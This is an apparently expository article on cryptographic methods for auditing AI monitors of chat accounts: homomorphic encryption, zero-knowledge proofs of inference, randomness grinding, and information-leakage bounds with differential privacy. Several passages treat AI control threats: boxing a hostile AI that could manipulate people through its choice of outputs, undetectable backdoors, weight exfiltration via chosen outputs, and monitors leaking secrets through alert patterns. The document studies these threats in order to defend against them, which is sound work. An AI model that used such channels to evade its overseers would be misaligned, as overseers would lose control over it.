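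Christiano's main caveat is that the scheme needs an automatic screen that prevents the AI from doing harm through its output. When a problem has one verifiably correct answer, the researchers can discard everything else, so the AI can only give that answer or fail to. But if several answers are acceptable, he notes, the AI can influence people by choosing which one to give.

Both conditions are hard for the chat service to meet. No automatic test can confirm that account 417,203 belongs to someone dangerous. If one could, the company would use it instead of the monitor. A written report also leaves a great deal of choice, because countless different 200-word accounts of the same messages could be accurate.

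Commenters on Christiano's post also focused on the screen. One critic thought that certifying a finished AI from a hostile designer would take much stronger proof techniques than building a friendly one directly. A defender of the scheme agreed that the friendliness test was its weak point but maintained that the quarantine was sound. Another participant suggested asking the AI for a textbook on friendliness, so that people could build the successor themselves. Someone objected that a textbook would be an enormous channel for manipulation, even if several generations of researchers rewrote it.

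Andrew Trask's 2017 tutorial on encrypted deep learning applies a similar idea to a small neural network. The network's weights stay encrypted during training, and nobody can read its predictions until the holder of the secret key decrypts them. The key holder can release one prediction at a time without releasing the network.

Discussion around the December 2023 post *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* returned to how much an AI could do with a few decrypted bits. One view was that even 256 bits would be too many if people outside the box examined them closely. In ordinary text encoding, 256 bits is 32 characters, and a 200-word report is about 10,000 bits.

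Christiano seems to have lost interest in the idea. In a comment that is evidently his, under *AI Safety Bounty for Practical Homomorphic Encryption*, he says that he wrote the 2010 post before he got seriously into AI safety and mostly found the idea amusing. He now expects AI systems to cause trouble because companies deploy them widely, well before anyone could gain much from an AI used only in such a restricted way. He recommends cheaper protection against physical leaks and caution about what people do with an AI's outputs.

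A reply from July 2026, *A solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, keeps the box but replaces homomorphic encryption with secure multiparty computation. Three parties run the dangerous program in shares, and no single party can learn anything about it, even with unlimited computing power. This removes the need to assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. (The post's author had earlier suggested a quantum encryption scheme with the same advantage, but then found a flaw in it.)

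The new assumption is that the three parties keep their shares separate, since any two of them can combine their shares to reconstruct the program. The post recommends placing the computers at least a kilometre apart, preferably in shielded rooms. In a demonstration with Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation that can in principle run any program, the protocol was only about three times slower than the unprotected version. But all three sets of shares were on one computer, so the test did not include the delay of sending messages between sites. When the owner combines the shares of the result, the output needs the same screening as in Christiano's scheme.

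### What encrypted inference costs

Kun (2024), an engineer who works on homomorphic encryption at Google, writes that software developers have usually heard that it can run programs on encrypted data and that it is too slow to be useful. *FHE can't save us*, a LessWrong post from August 2024, argues that it is too slow, and estimates that encrypted computation takes 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much work as ordinary computation.

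Suppose the monitor needs one second of ordinary computing per account. One machine could then check the chat service's million accounts in about 12 days. At the low end of the estimate, the same job would take 32 years on one machine or 12 days on a thousand, which a large company could afford for a small classifier. At the high end, it would take one machine almost 32,000 years, and nobody could afford that much computing.

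The range is the author's estimate, not a measurement of an encrypted language model, and some of the supporting figures are weak. The post reports that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit integers takes about 9 seconds. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, so each token would take some 2,300 years at that speed. Schemes such as CKKS avoid this by packing thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and processing them together. The post also gives a formula in which the amount of computation doubles with every additional sequential step. That cannot be right for a scheme with bootstrapping, where the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations.

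The post's conclusion is more convincing for its actual target, encrypting the entire training and evaluation of a frontier AI. Its author argues that no company under competitive pressure would accept the overhead, even if specialised chips reduced it to a factor of between 10 and 100. Christiano, in a comment, also considers a factor of 10 hard to accept. The operator of a monitor has a smaller task, because it can train the model normally and encrypt only the users' messages.

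*FHE can't save us* also warns that whoever controls the keys and the tests would decide whether a powerful AI is released, and that this power could be as dangerous as the AI. Dividing the keys among nations or institutions would spread the power. But the post estimates that also running the encrypted computation jointly would multiply the computational overhead by another 100 or more. The July 2026 proposal avoids this extra overhead by using shares instead of homomorphic encryption.

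Encryption also rules out the most obvious way to save money, which is to run a cheap classifier on every account and an expensive model only on the few that look suspicious. The provider can't tell which accounts look suspicious, so it has to run the expensive model on every account. The company could decrypt the classifier's results and send back a list of suspicious accounts, but then the provider would know who was on it.

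## What a zero-knowledge proof about a model's output establishes

With homomorphic encryption alone, the chat company cannot tell which program its cloud provider ran. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the chat company runs the model it announced. Zero-knowledge proofs address both problems.

### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

A *prover* tries to convince a *verifier* that a claim is true. The *witness* is the secret data that make it true, and only the prover has it. A zero-knowledge proof has three properties:

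- *Completeness*: if the claim is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts, except with a small probability α.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects, except with a small probability β, however the prover cheats.
- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. A simulator that lacks the witness can produce an equally convincing record of the conversation.

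In most practical systems, soundness holds only against provers with realistic computing power. Cryptographers call such systems *arguments*, although they are often loosely called "proofs".

To use one for the monitor, the operator first publishes a *commitment* C, a short value that fixes the model's weights, and a hash h of the messages. When the monitor M produces an output y, the operator proves this claim:

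I know weights W and an input x such that Commit(W) = C, Hash(x) = h and M_W(x) = y.

The proof must show that the operator knows W and x, because a proof that a suitable x merely exists would establish little. A hash is much shorter than a week of messages, so in principle a huge number of other inputs share the same h, and some of them might produce any output the operator likes. The operator therefore needs a proof with *knowledge soundness*, meaning that an extraction procedure could recover W and x from any prover able to convince the verifier. Nobody runs this procedure in practice, but its existence shows that a successful prover must have had the data.

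The operator should also mix random padding into the messages before hashing them. Otherwise anyone could guess the messages and check each guess against h, just as phone numbers can be recovered from their hashes.

### From a neural network to a proof

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main building blocks of these proofs. The operator first commits to the weights, often with a tree of hashes whose top value is C. The operator can later *open* the commitment at chosen points, showing values that the verifier can check against C. One commitment can be used for many proofs.

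The operator then writes the network as equations between whole numbers, using only the remainders after division by a large prime. A matrix multiplication becomes a set of sums of products. For functions that are awkward to write this way, the operator looks up outputs in a fixed table of permitted input-output pairs and proves that every pair it used is in the table.

An equation can hold for the remainders but be false for the actual numbers, as with the three chat companies, where a total of 200 counted as 0. This would let a prover change the computation unnoticed. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, and some sums inside a language model can reach half of that. Solberg's system therefore includes proven limits for every step that keep the numbers from wrapping around.

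The *sumcheck* protocol lets the verifier check a sum of products while avoiding most of the work of redoing it. Redoing the sum would be slow and would require the secret data. For example, a monitor might multiply the inputs 2, 5, 1 and 6 by the weights 3, 1, 4 and 2 and add up the results to get 27. If the four positions are numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, with a as the first digit and b as the second, the weights are the values of 3 + a − 2b and the inputs are the values of 2 − a + 3b + 2ab.

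1. The prover claims a total of 27. It adds up the products over both values of b, leaves a open, and sends the resulting formula, 11 + 5a. The verifier checks that the values at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to 27, and they do, since 11 + 16 = 27.
2. The verifier picks a random number for a, say 10, for which the formula gives 61. The prover sends the formula for the products at a = 10, which is −104 + 315b − 46b². Its values at b = 0 and b = 1 are −104 and 165, which add up to 61.
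3. The verifier picks a random number for b, say 7, for which the second formula gives −153. The prover opens its commitments at a = 10 and b = 7. The weights give −1 and the inputs give 153, and their product is −153, as it should be.

A prover who claimed 28 would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 11 + 6a. At a = 10 this gives 71 instead of 61, so the prover must then defend another false claim. Two different formulas of this kind agree at only a few points, so if the verifier picks from an enormous range of numbers, the prover's claim will almost certainly still be false at the last step, where the commitments reveal the error. The method saves no work with four terms, but a sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds.

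The opened values −1 and 153 reveal a little about the weights and inputs. A zero-knowledge version masks them with random numbers, but some of the fastest systems omit the masking.

In practice, the prover usually calculates the verifier's "random" picks by hashing everything it has sent so far. This turns the conversation into a file that anyone can check later. The verifier must also compare C with the approved model's commitment, which *NanoZK* (2026) lists as a separate step. A valid proof for some other C would not show that the approved model produced the output. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) notes that a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name".

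### What a proof costs

A proof takes far more computation than the model run it describes, because the prover has to account for every intermediate value. Solberg puts the number of committed values at about 600 billion for a 32-billion-parameter model run on 16,384 tokens.

Proving times fell quickly in 2025 and 2026. *ZKTorch* (2025) took 599 seconds to prove a run of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with about 120 million parameters, while the earlier system ZKML took 3,601 seconds on the same hardware. A more specialised system, zkGPT, takes less than 25 seconds and produces a proof of about 101 kilobytes, according to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025). *Jolt Atlas* (2026) took 14 seconds on a laptop for a model with only 250,000 parameters.

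*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), Lim and Yong, the review by Xia and colleagues, and Solberg all report results for larger models. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic.

| Model | Parameters | What the proof covers | Proving time | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 16 tokens | 526 seconds on 32 CPU threads | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| 13B model, with the system zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds on one GPU | Xia and colleagues |
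| Llama-2-70B | 70 billion | 5 of the run's 163 chunks | 1,259 seconds on a CPU server | Lim and Yong |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one GPU | Solberg |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on one GPU, averaged over batches of 24 | Solberg |

Checking a proof takes much less time than producing it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested zkLLM on Llama-2-7B and found that it took 388 seconds to prove a run and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. Times for different proof systems can be compared only to a rough order of magnitude, because the systems differ in hardware, security level and much else.

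At FlashProve's speed, one GPU could prove a run of 1,024 tokens for each of the chat service's million accounts in about three and a half months, and a hundred GPUs could do it in about a day. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the most probable next token, which is enough for a yes-or-no alert. A 200-word report needs an optional mode that checks each token against a looser standard. The commitment that hides the weights can be used for at most 688,127 batches, which is enough to check every account about 16 times with 24 accounts in each batch.

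Solberg's own proofs cost 6.4 cents each for 4,096 tokens, so one proof for each of a million accounts would cost $64,000. But they are not zero-knowledge. He estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, and the chat service would pass that number after producing proofs for 2 per cent of its accounts. The proofs also reveal values calculated from the users' messages, so in their present form they suit an auditor who is allowed to see the data.

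In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) called zero-knowledge proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters. It recommended special chips that sign a record of which software they loaded, which takes much less computation but requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. FlashProve has since weakened the objection about computation, but proving still takes 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as an ordinary system takes to read the same text, according to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026).

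Other systems reduce the work by checking only part of the computation. Lim and Yong check the first and last chunks of a run and a random sample of the rest. In their test with Llama-2-70B, they sampled 3 of the 161 other chunks, so they had a 1.9 per cent chance of catching a single false one. An auditor would need 37 independent audits of the same fault to have an even chance of finding it. Song also checks samples, and his default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the computation or of the generated tokens. These checks are good enough to catch a company that swaps in a cheaper model, but they don't guarantee catching an operator who deletes the word "not" from a 200-word report.

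### What a valid proof leaves open

If an auditor receives a complete and valid proof for the alert on account 417,203, the auditor knows that the committed program produced this alert from the committed input.

The input may still be false or incomplete. The operator could remove a message in which the user says the violent scenes are for a novel, then hash what is left. Bicakci identifies the same threat in grant applications, where someone could filter a proposal before the model reads it. If each message were signed, the auditor could detect alterations, but would need a trustworthy count of the messages to notice a missing one.

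The committed program may also be bad. In early experiments by Lim and Yong, converting a small language model to whole numbers damaged it so badly that it produced nonsense, and a proof system could still have certified that nonsense. Even a careful conversion changes a model somewhat. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. Similar versions of two newer models stay within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests. Because conversion changes the model, the operator has to use the whole-number version as its monitor, or the proof will describe a different model from the one that raised the alert.

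*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that a model can also contain harmful behaviour that no efficient examination can detect, in some cases even with full access to its weights and training data.

A commitment to the monitor's weights doesn't cover any tools it can use, such as a web search. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, notes that an agent's program can stay the same while it acquires new tools, so a commitment has to include the tools and permissions as well. Song explicitly excludes the truth of what outside tools return.

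Finally, an alert with a valid proof may still be a false alarm, because the claim being proved does not include whether the user intends to hurt anyone.

### Choosing the seed and discarding runs

Many language models choose their output partly at random. A number called the *seed* determines the random choices, so the proved claim becomes y = F(W, x, r), where F is the model's complete procedure and r is the seed.

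If the monitor gives account 417,203 a 30 per cent chance of an alert, an operator who wants an alert can run the monitor with ten seeds and have a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one. An operator who wants to avoid an investigation can find a run without an alert in fewer tries on average. Both outputs have valid proofs, because in each case the operator knows a W, x and r that produce the output. The verifier sees only the run that the operator submits.

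The remedy is to take the choice away. Solberg's system derives the seed from a number supplied by the client who requested the output. A monitored user makes no such request, so the chat service would need an outside source, such as a public *beacon* that publishes unpredictable numbers on a schedule. If the beacon publishes b, the rules can require

r = Hash(b, C, h, 417203).

The operator has to register C and h before the beacon publishes b. If the operator saw b first, it could add a space to the input or change the random padding, which would change h and produce a new seed. It could repeat this until it liked the result.

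Lim and Yong measured a similar attack on their sampling method. A dishonest worker can invent part of a run, commit to it, see which chunks the proof would have to cover, and start again if the sample includes the invented part. With GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. They recommend that an independent service record exactly one commitment per request before the random number used for sampling is generated, and that it tie any retry to the original request. The limit of one matters because a worker who registered a thousand commitments in advance could later pick one whose sample missed the invented part.

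Song's system combines numbers from the client and the provider, but doesn't protect against a provider that tries many numbers of its own. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) assumes trusted randomness and limited, auditable retries, since an operator who can choose seeds could also smuggle out information through the outputs it selects. With *DiFR* (2025), a verifier who has the model can rerun it with the shared randomness and compare the results.

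Public randomness leaves one provable output for each registered input, but the operator can still withhold a run it dislikes. If the operator had to register all million accounts in advance and provide a proof for each, any missing proof would be visible. Always choosing the most probable output would remove the need for a seed. Account 417,203 would then get no alert, because the probability of an alert is only 30 per cent.

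### When a check needs a physician or a laboratory

So far, everything the operator proves has been a calculation, but some checks also depend on a person's judgment or a physical experiment. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, by Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), gives two examples. An employer wants to check an AI's report that a worker is fit to work at heights, which requires a physician's judgment on confidential medical records. A company wants to know whether an AI-designed drug works, which requires a laboratory test of a molecule whose structure is a trade secret.

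The paper treats the physician or laboratory as an *oracle* f, which answers questions but doesn't reveal how it arrives at the answers. The prover has a secret w, such as the medical records, and claims that a checking procedure D accepts when it can consult the oracle:

D^f(x, w) = 1

Here x is the public conclusion. The prover and verifier can both query the oracle. Chiesa and colleagues prove that no general method can verify such claims in zero knowledge, even if the verifier runs for much longer than the original computation did.

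The proof uses an oracle whose answers are random but fixed, and which can be arranged in a table of zeros and ones with 2^m rows and m columns. Each row has a label of m bits, and the secret w is the label of a row that contains only zeros. Someone who knows w can check it by reading m entries. Without w, finding such a row is infeasible for large m, since each row has a 1 in 2^m chance of being all zeros.

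For m = 3, the table could look like this:

| Row label | Real answers | Answers the cheat pretends to have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 001 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 010 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 011 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 100 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 101 | 0 1 1 | **0 0 0** |
| 110 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 111 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |

The real table has no all-zero row, so the claim is false. The argument then goes as follows:

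1. A cheating prover picks a row at random, here 101, and pretends that its entries are all zeros. It runs the honest prover's program with these altered answers and passes the program's messages on to the verifier.
2. If the altered table were the real one, the claim would be true and the prover honest. By completeness, the verifier would almost always accept.
3. With the actual table the claim is false. By soundness, the verifier must almost always reject.
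4. The prover's messages are the same in both cases, and the two tables differ only in row 101. A verifier who never looks at that row sees no difference and so makes the same decision.
5. The verifier must therefore look at row 101, and to do that it has to know the label. The label is the secret.

The altered table is no giveaway, because it looks just like a random table that happens to have one all-zero row. In the exact result, ε is the probability that someone with the verifier's view of the conversation can name a valid secret, and

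α + β + ε ≥ (1 − 1/2^m)^(2^m).

The right-hand side is the chance that a random table has no all-zero row, which is above 0.36 for large m. If the verifier almost never makes a mistake, ε must be at least about 0.36. This rules out zero-knowledge protocols, as well as protocols that leak part of the secret and only keep the verifier from recovering all of it.

Proofs about the monitor's own calculations escape this result, because the verifier has no need to ask anyone outside about the messages.

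A second prover doesn't help. In a *debate*, one AI defends a claim and another attacks it before a judge, and the method relies on one of them being honest. If both know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only the defender knows it, the attacker and the judge together act as a single verifier, and the same theorem applies.

It helps if the oracle returns each answer a with a digital signature σ on the question q and the answer. The prover keeps the questions, answers and signatures to itself, because the questions would reveal the secret, and proves in zero knowledge that it has a w and a set of signed answers with which D accepts. Checking a signature is an ordinary calculation, so the verifier no longer needs to query the oracle. To prove a false claim, the prover would have to forge a signature. Chiesa and colleagues show that this works for every such computation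 with only a standard assumption about hash functions, and that the verifier's work stays small.

This construction depends heavily on the signer, who sees the questions, must sign only genuine answers, and must keep the signing key safe. If the chat service asked a psychologist whether the messages from account 417,203 read like fiction, the psychologist would have to read them. The proof could hide the messages from an auditor, but its conclusion would be no more reliable than the psychologist's judgment.

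The model also assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and people don't always do that. An operator could ask five psychologists and base its proof on the answer of the one who agreed with it, much as it could pick a convenient seed. A rule that the psychologist be chosen in advance and every question logged would limit this.

The impossibility result applies less directly to real judgments, because it shows that no method works for every oracle, and its example depends on answers that are independent random bits. A physician's answers follow patterns, and a question about a typical patient of a certain age with a certain condition may not identify anyone. A private check that uses such patterns could exist for a particular medical question. But the difficulty is realistic, because no one can independently test a secret molecule without obtaining it.

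### Proving that an action followed a policy

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes proving that an AI agent's action complies with a policy before the action takes place. Someone writes the policy as a formal *predicate*, a statement that is either true or false of any action. A compiler turns the predicate into equations, and the agent attaches a proof that they hold. The system that would carry out the action checks the proof and refuses to act if the check fails.

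Gabbay represents truth by zero and falsehood by any positive number. The statement t = u becomes (t − u)², which is zero only if t and u are equal. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any factor is.

Suppose the chat service allows an investigator to open an account only if the score is at least 80 and a supervisor has approved, or if a court has ordered it. Let R be 0 if the score is at least 80 and 1 otherwise. Let s be 1 if the supervisor has approved and q be 1 if there is a court order, and let both be 0 otherwise. The policy is then

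(R + (s − 1)²) × (q − 1)² = 0.

With a score of 87, approval and no court order, this gives (0 + 0) × 1 = 0, so the investigator may open the account. Without approval, it gives (0 + 1) × 1 = 1, so the system denies access. The certificate identifies the policy, the action and the proof system's approved settings, and it can keep the score and other private details secret.

Gabbay's paper sets out the mathematics and a certificate format but does not report a working system or its computing requirements. A working system would also need a source for the value of s, such as the supervisor's signature, because otherwise the agent could set s to 1 itself.

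The proof covers only the predicate as written. Gabbay notes that the proof doesn't show that the policy was wise or that the compiler was free of errors, and that mathematics alone cannot close this gap. If the chat service lowered the threshold from 80 to 8, investigators could open far more accounts, and every certificate would still be valid.

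## How much a fixed set of outputs can reveal

A secure protocol does not hide what can be inferred from its output, so an operator who wants to limit what the investigator learns has to limit the output. One way is to fix the *output alphabet*, the complete list of outputs that the monitor may release. A short list guarantees a limit on how much any monitor's output can reveal, but it protects some secrets much better than others.

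### The chance of a correct guess

Suppose one of the chat service's million account holders is the anonymous source of a newspaper story. The investigator has no idea which one, so a single guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. The monitor has processed every message, and those messages may well identify the source. *Min-entropy leakage* measures how much the monitor's output improves the investigator's chance of guessing correctly.

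Let p(x) be the probability that the investigator gives to secret x beforehand, and let p(y|x) be the probability that the monitor releases output y when the secret is x. The best guess is always the likeliest secret, so the chances of success before and after the output are

V_before = max_x p(x)

V_after = Σ_y max_x p(x) p(y|x)

The second line is an average over all possible outputs. The leakage is log₂(V_after / V_before), so one bit of leakage means the chance has doubled.

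Earlier researchers measured leakage with Claude Shannon's mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that this average suits a channel used many times, but not an attacker who sees only one or a few outputs. The computer scientist Geoffrey Smith proposed min-entropy leakage for that kind of attacker.

The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose monitor A identifies the source one week in ten, at random, and otherwise releases a blank, while monitor B always reveals which quarter of the accounts contains the source. Both leak about 2 bits by Shannon's measure, but in any given week an investigator has a 10 per cent chance of naming the source with monitor A and a four in a million chance with monitor B.

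### Why k outputs multiply the chance by at most k

The proof is short:

1. No probability exceeds 1, so p(x) p(y|x) is never more than p(x). For each output y, the largest such product is therefore at most V_before.
2. V_after adds up one such product for each output. With k possible outputs, it is at most k × V_before.

One yes-or-no output therefore raises the investigator's chance to at most two in a million. Ten raise it to at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1 per cent. Twenty can be enough to identify anyone, because they have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, more than the number of accounts.

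The twenty bits reveal the same amount whether the monitor releases them together or one a week. They could be the digits of the account number in binary, or the answers to a series of questions such as "Is the number above 500,000?", each of which halves the list of possible accounts.

The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor works. A very capable monitor could find secrets that a weaker one would miss, and it could choose the most damaging use of each bit. It still couldn't raise the chance by more than a factor of k, because that limit depends only on the number of outputs.

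The investigator may not need the exact secret. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) uses a *gain function* g(w, x) to measure success at other aims. The function gives the value of guess w when the secret is x, and it can reward guessing part of a secret, a property of it, a value close to it, or the right answer within several tries. The same limit applies to all these aims, whatever the investigator believed beforehand, provided that gains are never negative. Each output y contributes at most max_x p(y|x) times the best expected gain available without the output. Each of these factors is at most 1, so k outputs can multiply the expected gain by at most k. Researchers call this result the *Miracle Theorem*.

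*An Operational Approach* (2018) instead lets the attacker guess any function of the secret, even a randomised one, and uses the function whose guess improves most. The resulting measure is the same as the earlier one, even though this attacker seems stronger, as Zarrabian and Sadeghi (2024) note in *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow*.

The limit also covers facts that are not in the messages but are correlated with them, such as an account holder's religion. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues) proves that an output cannot leak more about such a fact than the output's *capacity*, the most it can leak about anything. The paper also gives an exact formula for the capacity, log₂ Σ_y max_x p(y|x). For a monitor without randomness, this is the logarithm of the number of outputs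 it uses, and noise makes it smaller.

### What a factor of two can mean

Doubling the chance of guessing a secret does little harm if the chance was one in a million, but is serious if it was 40 per cent. If a secret has only two equally likely values, one bit can reveal it. The bound is therefore strong for a secret like the source's identity and almost useless for a question like whether a particular person is ill.

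Alvim and colleagues illustrate this with a system that holds random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and reveals one of them. For an attacker who wants the entire list, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still practically zero. For an attacker who needs only one password, no matter whose, it rises from about 0.1 per cent to certainty. The leakage is 10 bits in both cases, so Alvim and colleagues also measure the difference between the chances of success before and after the password is revealed. This difference is negligible for the first attacker and about 0.999 for the second.

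The bound is also an average, so a single output can reveal far more. Suppose the monitor's only output is whether the source is account 417,203. A "yes" identifies the source with certainty, while a "no" barely helps the investigator. Since "yes" has a probability of one in a million, the investigator's average chance of guessing correctly is exactly two in a million, as the bound allows.

How much a yes-or-no check leaks depends on how likely each answer is. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) calculates that checking one guess at a random 64-bit password leaks only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits by Shannon's measure, because the answer is almost always "no". If both answers were equally likely, the check would leak one bit, the most that two possible outputs can leak.

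### Counting every output

The bound applies only if the operator counts every outcome the recipient can distinguish, including silence and error messages. If an alert can arrive in any of 60 seconds, a monitor can use the delay to send almost 6 more bits. A strict functionality would therefore release a result for every account at a fixed time, in a fixed format.

For the three formats that the chat service might use, the limits per account are:

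| Output | Possible outputs | Most that one release can leak | Most that 20 releases can leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 2 | 1 bit | 20 bits |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 bits | 133 bits |
| 200-word report | About 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 10,000 bits | About 200,000 bits |

For a written report, the limit is too high to protect anyone.

Alerts on a million accounts add up to a million bits. If one program processes all the accounts together, it could encode one user's messages in the alerts on other accounts. To prevent this, the functionality can run the monitor on each account separately, so that a user's messages affect only that user's alert. The monitor then cannot detect a plot spread over several accounts.

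The operator can also limit what repeated alerts reveal by ending the series at the first alert. A weekly alert that can go on and off has 2⁵² possible histories in a year, enough to leak 52 bits. Ending the series at the first alert leaves only 53 histories, one for each week in which the alert might come and one for no alert, which can leak at most about 5.7 bits.

### What a total reveals about one person

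A total over many people usually reveals much less about each person than the number of possible totals would allow. In *On the generic structures of the protocols for quantum auction*, Sandhu, Mishra and Pathak (2026) calculate how much an outsider learns about one contributor from a sum. They assume that the contributions are independent whole numbers from 0 to 99, all equally likely, so each contains 6.64 bits by Shannon's measure of information.

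| Contributors | Leakage about each one |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.721 bits |
| 3 | 0.316 bits |
| 5 | 0.163 bits |
| 10 | 0.076 bits |
| 20 | 0.037 bits |
| 50 | 0.015 bits |

The leakage falls roughly in proportion to the number of contributors, but it never reaches zero. Widening the range of possible contributions doesn't eliminate it either. Sandhu and colleagues point out that reducing it further requires changing the function, for instance by adding noise to the sum.

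A contributor learns more than an outsider. In the three-company sum, company A could subtract its own count and learn that the other two totaled 30. A sum of two numbers leaks 0.721 bits about each on average, but this one leaks 1.7 bits about B's count because it leaves only 31 possible values. All these figures are for a single sum and don't cover an investigator who compares two overlapping totals.

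Min-entropy leakage gives a similar result for two contributors. In *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations*, Ah-Fat and Huth (2019) show that for a weighted sum of two unknown, equally likely numbers, the chance of guessing one of them from the total depends on how many different totals are possible. Two numbers from 0 to 99 form 10,000 pairs but only 199 totals, so seeing the total raises the chance of guessing one number from 1 per cent to 1.99 per cent.

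A score that combines several counts can still reveal each count if they are weighted differently. Suppose a score is three times the number of complaints about a user, from 0 to 3, plus four times the number of days with violent messages, from 0 to 6. Each of the 28 possible pairs of counts gives a different score, so an investigator who sees a score of 17 knows that there were three complaints and two days with violent messages. With equal weights, there would be only 10 possible scores, and most of them would fit several pairs.

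Other functions reveal a lot about their inputs, however wide the range of possible inputs. *Two and Three-Party Digital Goods Auctions* (Ah-Fat and Huth, 2020) studies a sale in which a secure computation takes two secret bids and announces the price that earns the seller the most. The price always equals one of the bids. If bids range from 1 to 9, someone who sees the price can guess a particular bid correctly five times in nine. If they range from 1 to 100, the chance is still just over half, compared with 1 per cent before the announcement. Cryptographers call whatever the intended output reveals the "acceptable leakage". Ah-Fat and Huth object that the literature has largely ignored this leakage, and argue that participants should be able to judge whether it is acceptable.

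### How to compute and what to compute

In *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (2011), Amos Beimel, Kobbi Nissim and Eran Omri distinguish between deciding what to compute and deciding how to compute it. The first decision determines what the result reveals about the people in the data, and the second determines what the parties learn during the computation. The natural approach is to make the decisions in that order, and the paper examines whether making them together can work better.

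Ideally, a safe function would reveal nothing about a person that the recipient couldn't have learned without it. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed this standard in 1977. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proved that no useful function can meet it, because there is always some background knowledge that would let a recipient learn something new about a person from the output.

For example, suppose a colleague knows that Maria earns exactly twice the national average. Publishing the average reveals her salary, even if she never took part in the survey.

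The general proof constructs such background knowledge for any useful release. Suppose the chat service publishes its weekly number of alerts, and nobody can predict whether it will be odd or even. Someone tells the investigator that the number will be odd if Maria has a certain illness and even otherwise. Neither this hint nor the published number reveals anything about Maria on its own, but together they reveal whether she is ill. The same method works for every useful release, because a release is useful only if readers learn something from it that they could not have predicted.

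Hints like this are contrived, but the salary example shows that ordinary knowledge can have the same effect. The result rules out only a promise of no harm at all. Designers can still limit the leakage, as the capacity bound does, or promise that taking part makes little difference to a person.

### Differential privacy and its budget

*Differential privacy* makes that second promise. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, in *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, describe the idea as requiring that any answer be about as likely for one database as for another that differs in one individual. Formally, a randomised program M is ε-differentially private if, for any two such databases D and D′ and any set S of outputs,

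Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

In differential privacy, a smaller epsilon means stronger privacy. Publishing the average still reveals Maria's salary, but it would have revealed it almost as surely if her answers had been left out.

To publish the number of alerts this way, the company can add random noise to it. One person changes the count by at most 1. If the probability density of the noise z is proportional to e^(−ε|z|), then shifting the count by 1 changes the density of any published number by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.5, the average size of the noise is about 2, which hardly matters if the true number is 1,000.

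The definition limits how much the investigator can learn, by Bayes' rule. Suppose the investigator knows everyone else's record and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the holder of account 417,203 wrote a particular message. A report at epsilon 0.5 can change the odds by a factor of at most e^0.5, or 1.65, so the chance rises to at most 1.6 per cent.

The factors multiply when there are several reports with fresh noise, so their epsilons add up. This is called *composition*. Ten reports at epsilon 0.5 have a total epsilon of 5 and can change the odds by a factor of up to about 148. A chance of 1 per cent could then rise to 60 per cent. (Other versions of the theorem give a smaller total for long series, in exchange for a small probability that the guarantee fails.)

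An operator can set a *query budget*, a total epsilon after which the system stops answering questions. With a budget of 1, the investigator gets two reports at epsilon 0.5 each. The budget has to cover every recipient who might share results. If it refills each month, it limits only what a single month's reports reveal.

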